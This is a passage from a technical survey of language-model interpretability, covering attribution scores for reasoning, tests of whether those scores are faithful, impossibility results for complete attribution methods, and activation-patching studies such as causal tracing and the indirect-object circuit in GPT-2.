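The scores keep their signs, and a passage's share is the sum of its tokens' scores. But as with LRP's equal split, the scores for a product of three inputs depend on which pair the network multiplies first.

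Reasoning tokens score zero here because their embeddings are the same in both runs, but the choice of target still affects the scores of prompt tokens. If the reasoning has copied a fact from the prompt, masking the original leaves the copy in place, so the fact may score near zero when the target is the answer alone. Including the reasoning in the target also credits the fact for making the copy more likely.

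Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with the 1,243 examples released with FlashTrace, which cover 13 tasks. Their deletion test replaces prompt tokens with the end-of-text token in 20 steps, starting with the highest-scoring tokens. Of seven methods, DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on ten tasks and FlashTrace on the other three, which all involve looking up several keys in a long text. The table also shows how much of the marked evidence was in the highest-scoring 10% of tokens.

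| Task | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up two keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 46.3% | 67.2% |
| look up eight keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| find eight values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| maths problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | – | – |
| MoreHopQA | 0.128 | 0.070 | – | – |

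On the eight-key task, DeltaTrace found more of the evidence but had the worse deletion score, so which method is better depends on the measure. The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace in general, since both use the same target and replacement token. On Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some attention layers with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace had the better deletion score on nine of the 13 tasks.

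DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and one backward pass. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, including the model's weights. FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB. DeltaTrace processes attention in small blocks, so its extra memory grows linearly with the length of the text, but the computation for ordinary attention still grows with the square of the length.

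### Scoring segments of reasoning

The same tools can score the reasoning itself. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, split a model's reasoning wherever it changes direction with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They use Integrated Gradients to score every token's effect on the correct answer, then compute two numbers for a segment of $N$ tokens with scores $a_1, \dots, a_N$:

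$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\sum_n a_n\right|}{\sum_n |a_n|}$$

A segment of two tokens with scores of 3 and −1 has a strength of 2.8 and a consistency of 0.5. In reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total strength.

Wang and colleagues rejected leave-one-out because removing an early segment barely changes the answer when the later text that builds on it remains. Integrated Gradients partly avoids this problem by fading all the text together, but it still can't show whether the early segment caused the model to write the later ones. Training models only on segments with high strength and moderate consistency raised accuracy by up to 4.7% and shortened answers by up to 18%, compared with training on the whole text. The scores are evidently useful for choosing training data,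 but this doesn't show that they describe the model's reasoning correctly.

In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues combine attention and gradients to map which steps influence which. They report that early layers sometimes focus too heavily on the current step and hardly use earlier context.

### Letting the model write again

All these methods explain a fixed text. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model continue differently. For each sentence $s_i$ in a piece of reasoning, they generate 100 continuations that start just before it and 100 that start just after it. From the first group, they keep only those in which the replacement sentence $s'_i$ differs in meaning from $s_i$. The importance of the sentence is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

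$$\text{importance}(s_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid s'_i \not\approx s_i)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid s_i)\,\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the distributions are identical. If only two answers are possible, and the right one appears 40% of the time without the sentence and 80% with it, the sentence's importance is 0.38. The measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence helped.

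In one example, the model had to say how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four, which would have given the wrong answer, 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which led to the right answer, 19. Continuations written after this sentence were much more likely to be correct. Forcing the model to answer immediately at each point did not reveal this effect, because the model still had to do the conversion after deciding on it.

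Bogdan and colleagues analysed 20 pieces of reasoning by a 14-billion-parameter model, half of which ended in a wrong answer. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence on the final answer. When they instead forced the model to answer partway through its reasoning, calculations had the most influence. This is probably because once the model has chosen a plan, it does the calculation in nearly every continuation.

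Fixing the response shows which parts of the context made this particular text likely. This helps when checking whether an answer relied on a document. Resampling shows whether the model would have reached a different conclusion had it written something else at one point, which is more useful for finding where an argument went wrong. The two methods can give considerably different results. Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed, blocked attention to one sentence at a time, and measured the effect on the predictions for each later sentence. These effects had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The methods disagree partly because of random noise and partly because resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences.

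Resampling needs no access to the weights, but it takes a lot of computation. The reasoning averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations for every sentence would take roughly 30 million tokens for one piece of reasoning, if each continuation brings the text to about its original length. The estimates are still noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original sentence.

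*Thought Branches* (2025) found that after a sentence is replaced, models often write the same idea again, which makes the original sentence look unimportant. To correct for this, it counts only continuations in which the idea never returns.

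## Checking whether token scores are faithful

Several tests are meant to measure how faithful a set of attribution scores is, but each can pass unfaithful scores or fail faithful ones. It makes sense to start with the tests that need less compute because they only run the existing model, before those that require training new models.

### Scores from a model with random weights

The first check is whether the scores depend on anything the model learned. The tester replaces the trained weights with random numbers, in every layer or one layer at a time, and computes the scores again. If the scores barely change, they can't describe what the model learned. This check comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by Adebayo and colleagues, which Ding and Koehn (2021) cite in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* as a warning against judging scores by eye.

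Attention rollout is an example of how a method could fail. In the earlier two-word example, "bad" put a weight of 0.6 on "not" in every layer, and "not" ended up with 99% of the total after twelve layers. If a model with random weights spreads its attention evenly, the weight is 0.5 and "not" still ends up with $1 - 0.75^{12}$, or 97%, so nearly all of the score comes from the order of the words.

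Passing this check proves little. Scores drawn at random would also change completely when the weights change.

### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Deletion tests remove the words that a method ranks highest and measure how the prediction changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed two such measures. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ on text $x$, and let $r$ be the selected words:

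$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability when the selected words $r$ are deleted from the text, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only $r$ is kept, and should be close to zero. We can calculate both for the two invented review functions, using each function's value in place of a probability.

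| Review | Selected word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | "not" | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| "not" and "bad" | "bad" | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| "superb" and "wonderful" | "superb" | 0 | 0 |

In the first review, "not" is the better choice on both measures. In the second, "superb" has perfect sufficiency but the worst possible comprehensiveness, because "wonderful" still supports the prediction after "superb" is removed. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the method chose the wrong words or that the text contains redundant evidence.

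When $r$ is a single word, comprehensiveness equals that word's leave-one-out score. No method can then score higher than leave-one-out, so the test partly measures how closely a method resembles the test itself. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also both run the model on fragments unlike its training text, and the fragments are usually shorter for sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that these measures are the best, and they treat how to measure faithfulness as an open question. Their datasets also include words that people marked as evidence, but agreement with those marks measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

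Testers can remove tokens gradually instead of choosing one cut-off. Huang and Chan deleted 5% of the tokens at a time, highest scores first, and measured how readily the model's answer changed. They also ran the reverse test, insertion, adding the highest-scoring tokens back first. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews (IMDb) and on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Good scores give high values for deletion and low values for insertion.

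| Scores from | Deletion, IMDb | Deletion, BoolQ | Insertion, IMDb | Insertion, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last-layer attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.085 | 0.189 |
| gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.114 |
| random numbers | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.209 |

Attention did better than gradient × input on the reviews but worse on the questions. On the reviews, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random numbers at deletion but clearly better at insertion. A paper that reported only one of these four columns could reach a different conclusion about which method is best, depending on the column.

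### Keeping each word with a probability

Soft deletion tests use the size of each score as well as the ranking. They were meant to be gentler than cutting out words, and Zhao and Shan used two of them, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, to evaluate ReAGent. The test treats a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 as the probability of keeping token $i$, and sets the embedding to zero if the token is not kept. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities move from $P$ to $P'$ with the Hellinger distance:

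$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p'_k}\big)^2}$$

This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let $P_s$ be the prediction when the test keeps tokens with probability $s_i$, $P_{1-s}$ the prediction when it keeps them with probability $1 - s_i$, and $P_0$ the prediction when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

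$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; H(P, P_0) - H(P, P_s)\big)}{H(P, P_0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P, P_{1-s})}{H(P, P_0)}$$

Soft-NS is a form of sufficiency and Soft-NC a form of comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan found that both measures can reward a method simply for giving high scores. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives the same words 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is identical, but Soft-NS keeps three words on average for the first method and only one for the second. The prediction for the first method will usually be closer to the original because the model receives more of the text. Soft-NC has the same bias because it removes more words for the first method.

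On IMDb reviews with Llama, this bias put random numbers in second place on Soft-NS:

| Scores from | Words kept on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| random numbers | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

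Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Their correction, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For $\pi = 0.5$, the first method in the example needs $\alpha \approx 2.56$, which turns its scores into 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27. The second needs $\alpha \approx 0.48$ and gets 0.64, 0.56, 0.46 and 0.33. Both now keep two words on average. The results can still differ because the gaps between the scores differ, so the corrected test also measures how well the scores work as probabilities. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

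Huang and Chan tested nine sets of scores, one of them random, on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. No method dominated on sufficiency. Seven of the methods had averages within 0.02 of one another on each model, while the random scores now came last. ReAGent came second to last, but to save time they had limited it to 32 steps per run, far fewer than it took on average in Zhao and Shan's experiments.

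Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. The runner-up was DeepLIFT, which compares activations with those from a reference input. Grad-ELLM led it by 0.032 on one model and 0.003 on the other. The larger lead depends on BoolQ, where the values were several times higher than on the other datasets. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM would average about 0.55 on that model, behind attention and Value Zeroing at about 0.57. Huang and Chan used these measures to choose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model, and that tuning could easily produce a lead of 0.003.

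Random scores beat at least two attribution methods on average comprehensiveness for each model. On SST-2's short reviews, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when the test kept roughly 50% to 65% of the tokens. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context to do the task. They also acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text.

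A further test froze the attention weights at their values on the original text, so removing a word affected only the content passed on, not where the model attended. Grad-ELLM no longer led on both models, and several methods consistently did better than raw attention. Some words evidently receive a lot of attention but contribute little content that matters to the prediction.

### Removing words and training again

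Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. The test comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and has four steps:

1. Score the inputs of every training and test example.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share, for instance 10%, with a fixed value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training examples and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples.
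4. Repeat for larger shares, training five models each time because results vary between training runs.

A steeper fall in accuracy is supposed to mean better scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that unfamiliar inputs can no longer explain the fall, because the new model has trained on altered inputs. The test takes a lot of computation, since comparing four methods at five levels of removal requires 100 training runs.

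The new model can also learn to use information that the original model ignored. Suppose "superb" and "wonderful" always occur together in a set of reviews, and a classifier relies only on "superb". A faithful method ranks "superb" first. When that word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "wonderful" and accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful method appears to have failed. The 2018 paper acknowledges that accuracy might not fall until all redundant inputs are removed. According to *GANMEX* (2020), the test therefore measures whether a method finds the important features of a dataset more than whether it explains a particular model.

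Using a fixed replacement value also causes problems, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) lists several studies that found them. For example, if a method tended to remove the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones, a new model could learn the label from the position of the gap.

ROAR can also favour methods whose scores vary smoothly across an image. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports this "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, a later variant. Signs of it had already appeared in the 2021 paper on predictive information. Two methods with smooth score maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, which performed about as well as they did once its maps were blurred. Blurring adds no information about the model, so the improvement did not come from greater faithfulness. This evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels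 carry similar information, and the bias may be weaker in text.

### Planting the right answer

If researchers already know which words a model uses, they don't have to judge scores by their effects. Bastings and colleagues arranged this by planting invented tokens that determined the label, as described earlier. Their modified datasets were 20% larger than the originals. When a shortcut used two tokens, they also put one of them into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that the token alone would not mark a review as artificial.

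They measured precision, which is the share of planted tokens found at the top of the ranking. If the shortcut has two tokens, only the top two places count. These are the results on SST-2:

| Model and scores | One token | Token plus context token | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
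| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients with a mask reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient × input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT, while the gradient norm does better on BERT. A method that succeeds on a simple shortcut may also fail on a harder one. On the longer IMDb reviews, gradient × input found every planted token in the LSTM when the label depended on that token alone, but only 35% of the tokens when the label also depended on a context token.

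A method's settings affect how faithful its scores are. For ordered pairs in online comments, LIME's precision on BERT rose from 0.51 with 100 altered texts to 0.78 with 3,000. LIME also did better in several tests when it replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token had appeared during BERT's fine-tuning.

Precision does not show how low a method ranks the important tokens it misses. In one LSTM test, the norm and the average of the gradient had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60), but to find both planted tokens, a reader would have to go through a mean of 13 words with the norm and 21 with the average.

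An invented token that determines the label is unusually easy to find, because the evidence in real text is often spread across many words that each matter a little. When the label depends on the order of two tokens, a method can rank both tokens first without showing that their order matters.

### Using grammar as the answer

Researchers can use grammar rules to determine which words should score highly, without planting cues in the text. Ding and Koehn ran this test on language models that predict the next word, using verbs that must agree with a noun in number and pronouns that must agree in gender. When a model predicts a singular verb, the highest-scoring singular noun should score above the highest-scoring plural noun. When it wrongly predicts a plural verb, the plural noun should score higher, so the test also covers the model's mistakes.

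The next word depends on more than grammatical number, however. After "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" help the model choose "vote" over "sing". Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with one trained to predict only "singular" or "plural", or the gender of the pronoun, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The table shows how often gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad each passed the test on a transformer. SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of the input with added noise. Random scores pass about half the time.

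| Scores from | Number, newspaper text | Number, template sentences | Gender, long documents | Gender, template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient × input | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

Ding and Koehn count agreement with the word a grammarian would choose as a test of plausibility, since the model may use something else. To test faithfulness, they checked whether scores stay the same when the model's reasoning should stay the same. They first changed "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because", which keeps the genders the same, and correlated the two sets of scores. They also compared the scores for a 16-layer transformer with those for a 4-layer one trained to imitate it.

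SmoothGrad was the most consistent method for the transformer, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78 after changing the nouns and 0.57 to 0.69 between the two models. Gradient × input had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.29 between the models. On the QRNN, another architecture, SmoothGrad passed 79% of the gender tests with template sentences, but its correlation after changing the nouns was at most 0.24. It usually gave a higher score to a noun of the right gender, while the scores of the other words changed from one sentence to the next.

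A method can give consistent scores without being faithful. For example, a method that scored words only by position would get a perfect correlation when only the nouns change. A low correlation between two models is also ambiguous, because the smaller one may have learned to give the same answers in a different way.

Results for one model don't carry over to another, even within an architecture. Integrated Gradients passed 80% of the number tests with template sentences on the QRNN and 98% on a version with one fewer layer. Ding and Koehn found no clear pattern when they varied the size of their transformers. They advise testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

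### When methods agree or disagree

Attribution methods often disagree, so comparing their scores cannot replace these tests. Krishna and Neely each reported low rank correlations between methods. Bastings and colleagues give an example from a BERT classifier of film reviews. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under the gradient norm, the lowest under both gradient × input and LIME, and a middling one under Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in the reviews could not tell from these scores whether it did.

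Some disagreement is harmless, because gradient norms are unsigned and the other three methods give signed scores. LRP and leave-one-out likewise differ partly because they use different rules to divide credit among tokens.

Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their scores are faithful, because the methods can share a flaw. In the BERT experiments, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference had the same precision as gradient × input, to two decimal places, in all nine tests, yet both found only 29% to 59% of the planted tokens. Gradients and leave-one-out both wrongly score "superb" and "wonderful" as unimportant, for the same reason.

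In one example from Ding and Koehn, a small transformer was given "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" and correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three of the methods they tested gave the highest score to "recovery". The methods may all be wrong, or the model may have based its prediction on the nearest singular noun. Replacing "recovery" with a plural noun and running the model again would help decide between these explanations.

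### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

Even exact scores may not answer the question a user has in mind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a large group of methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It studies questions about how the output changes when one feature moves a limited distance from its current value and the others stay fixed. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital might ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

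The theorem has three premises:

1. The method is complete and linear. If there are several reference inputs, completeness refers to their average output. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least some of the reference lies outside the range that the question covers.
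3. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any function that behaves in a chosen way within that range and consists of two straight pieces outside it. Networks with ReLU satisfy this if they are large enough and the chosen behaviour is itself made of straight pieces.

Bilodeau and colleagues show from these premises that, for any score and any behaviour within the range, some model in the class has both. A function with one input, whose reference value is 0 and real value is 1, shows why.

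| Function | Score at 1 | Behaviour around 1 |
|---|---|---|
| rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | rising |
| rises from 0 to 1 halfway, then stays flat | 1 | flat |
| rises from 0 to 1.5 halfway, then falls to 1 | 1 | falling |

Completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ in every row, so the score can't show whether a small increase in the input would raise the output. Two functions can also be identical around 1 but have different scores because they differ at 0.

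Now suppose a user applies some rule to the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity its worst-case chance when the output falls. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Researchers do draw such conclusions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

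The guarantee fails over the whole class of models, but the scores may still be useful for some trained networks. The methods work for linear models, for example. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases. For simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, they proved that under certain conditions the sign of the score is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested how well the scores predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables but were also close to guessing on images.

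None of these experiments used text. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which would cover replacing a word with other words. If a word can only be present or absent, the second premise fails, so the theorem doesn't apply. The scores can still mislead in that case. In "not bad", for example, the Shapley value of "bad" is 0, although removing the word lowers the output by 2.

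The theorem does not apply to the gradient because the gradient is not complete. Where the gradient exists, it always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, but it may not do so for larger changes.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and choosing a method that answers it directly, if necessary by running the model many times. To find out whether an output depends on a feature, one can try $n$ random values within the range $\delta$ and see whether any of them moves the output by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

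$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require roughly 20,000. Trying every possible change to a prompt is therefore infeasible, but a narrow question may need only a few runs. To learn whether a name in a loan application affects a model's decision, one can replace it with other names and compare the answers. Faster methods exist for broader questions, though Bilodeau and colleagues note that it is unclear which tasks they provably work for.

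## Changing internal components to find their effects

Deleting a word from the input shows how the word affected the output, but not which parts of the network used it. To find those parts, researchers change an attention head, an MLP block or a neuron while the model runs and measure how the output changes. Most of these experiments are versions of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run.

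### Restoring one component at a time

Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt and "The Colosseum is in" as the corrupted one. Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The procedure has four steps:

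1. Run the clean prompt and store the activation of every component.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored clean value. Later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.
4. Measure how far the target moves back towards its clean value, then repeat step 3 for the next component.

The target is usually a logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers normalise the effect by the gap between the two original runs:

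$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and restoring one head raises it to 0.5. The head's score is 3.5/7, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. A head that works against the right answer gets a negative score.

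Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, so it takes a lot of computation on large models. People often use faster gradient estimates instead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat activation patching as the standard for judging these estimates.

### Restoring and removing

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the clean prompt and inserting one activation from the corrupted run. This tests whether the model needs the component to produce the answer, while restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to bring the answer back.

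These tests can give opposite results. Suppose heads A and B output $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. For each of the three functions below, the target is also 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How the target depends on the heads | Restoring A alone | Removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
| either is enough: $\min(1, a + b)$ | +1 | 0 |
| both are necessary: $ab$ | 0 | −1 |
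| each adds half: $0.5a + 0.5b$ | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The results for B are the same. When either head is enough, removing one changes nothing, as when leave-one-out gave zero to "superb" and "wonderful". Restoring either one brings back the whole answer, so their restoration scores add up to twice the effect. Of the two methods, only removal finds the heads when both are necessary.

Patching in both directions distinguishes the three cases here, but larger groups of components can interact in more ways. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that a complete account of $n$ components would take $2^n$ runs, or about $10^{43}$ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small.

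### What to put in a component's place

Without a matched prompt, a researcher can remove a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Suppose an attention head's output is 6 on the prompt under study, 5 on average and 4 on a matched prompt, and the target equals this output. Replacing the output with zero lowers the target by 6, replacing it with the average lowers the target by 1, and replacing it with the matched value lowers the target by 2. Using zero also removes the part of the output that is constant across prompts, which later layers may depend on.

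In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) replaced components' outputs with averages because replacing them with zeros gave noisy results. Averaging removes only information that varies between the averaged prompts. One name appears twice in each of their test sentences, so averaging over these sentences would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. To remove it, they averaged over sentences with three different names.

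A third option is to replace the activation with one from another prompt chosen at random. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew activations from 15 other prompts for each removal. On average this reduced a layer's own contribution to the answer to about zero, but single replacements varied so much that a study using only one or two could be badly wrong.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

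*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes the idea of a mediator from the study of cause and effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator between the drug and the disease. In a language model, an attention head or neuron can mediate between an input word and the output.

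They measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave these words 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. Vig and colleagues distinguished three effects of changing "nurse" to "man", each expressed as a proportional change in the ratio:

- The total effect is the change when everything responds to the new word, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.
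- The indirect effect through a neuron is the change when the prompt still has "nurse" but the neuron takes its value from the "man" prompt.
- The direct effect is the change when the prompt has "man" but the neuron keeps its value from the "nurse" prompt.

The neuron experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. A neuron here is any entry of a layer's output vector at the profession word. The attention head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". These experiments changed "she" to "he" and replaced the heads' attention weights instead of their outputs.

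In GPT-2 small, replacing ten heads selected by a search was enough to match the effect of replacing all 144. The first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. Many of the other heads reduced the effect. Replacing about 4% of neurons was enough to match the effect of replacing all of them.

In all five sizes of GPT-2, the heads' separate effects added up to within about 11% of their joint effect. The sum for neurons was much further from their joint effect. In GPT-2 small, it was 4.0, while replacing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another, but part of the gap may come from measuring bias as a ratio. If each of 1,000 neurons raised the ratio by 0.5% regardless of the others, their effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply the ratio by $1.005^{1000}$, or about 147. On a logarithmic scale, which is the scale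 of logit differences, the same effects would add up. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias.

They found similar patterns for attention heads in two other left-to-right models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, and mixed results in BERT and related models. All these models date from 2020 or earlier.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version of patching they called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. For example, GPT-2 XL completes the clean prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They corrupted this prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", rather than writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. They then restored one internal state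 at a time to its clean value and measured the probability of the right answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. States at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which is less surprising because the model makes its prediction there. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6.

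Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of restoring a clean state depended on the MLP blocks. They restored the state but held the MLP blocks at the same position at their corrupted values, so the restored state couldn't change the blocks' output. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention blocks fixed didn't produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

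### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues tried to find every attention head that GPT-2 small uses to complete prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples, and the difference averaged 3.56 across all examples.

Patching a head's output measures the change's total effect, including its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the effect along one route. They take a head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names and pass it to a chosen receiver, either another head or the final logits, without letting other attention heads carry the change there. The layers after the receiver then run normally.

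They began at the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in the late layers directly raise the logit of the correct name. These "name movers" copy whichever name they attend to, and they put an average of 59% of their attention on the indirect object. They then used path patching into the name movers to find four heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Those four depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Two more heads lower the correct name's logit, perhaps because less confident predictions reduce the penalty for mistakes in training.

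Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a given behaviour. When they replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP blocks in place, so the circuit explains only the heads' part of the computation.

A circuit can pass this test and still be incomplete. If a model has two separate circuits that can each produce the behaviour, either one will reproduce it alone. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the logit differences. These stayed similar when the removed heads were random or all of one type. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit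 lacks something that the model can use.

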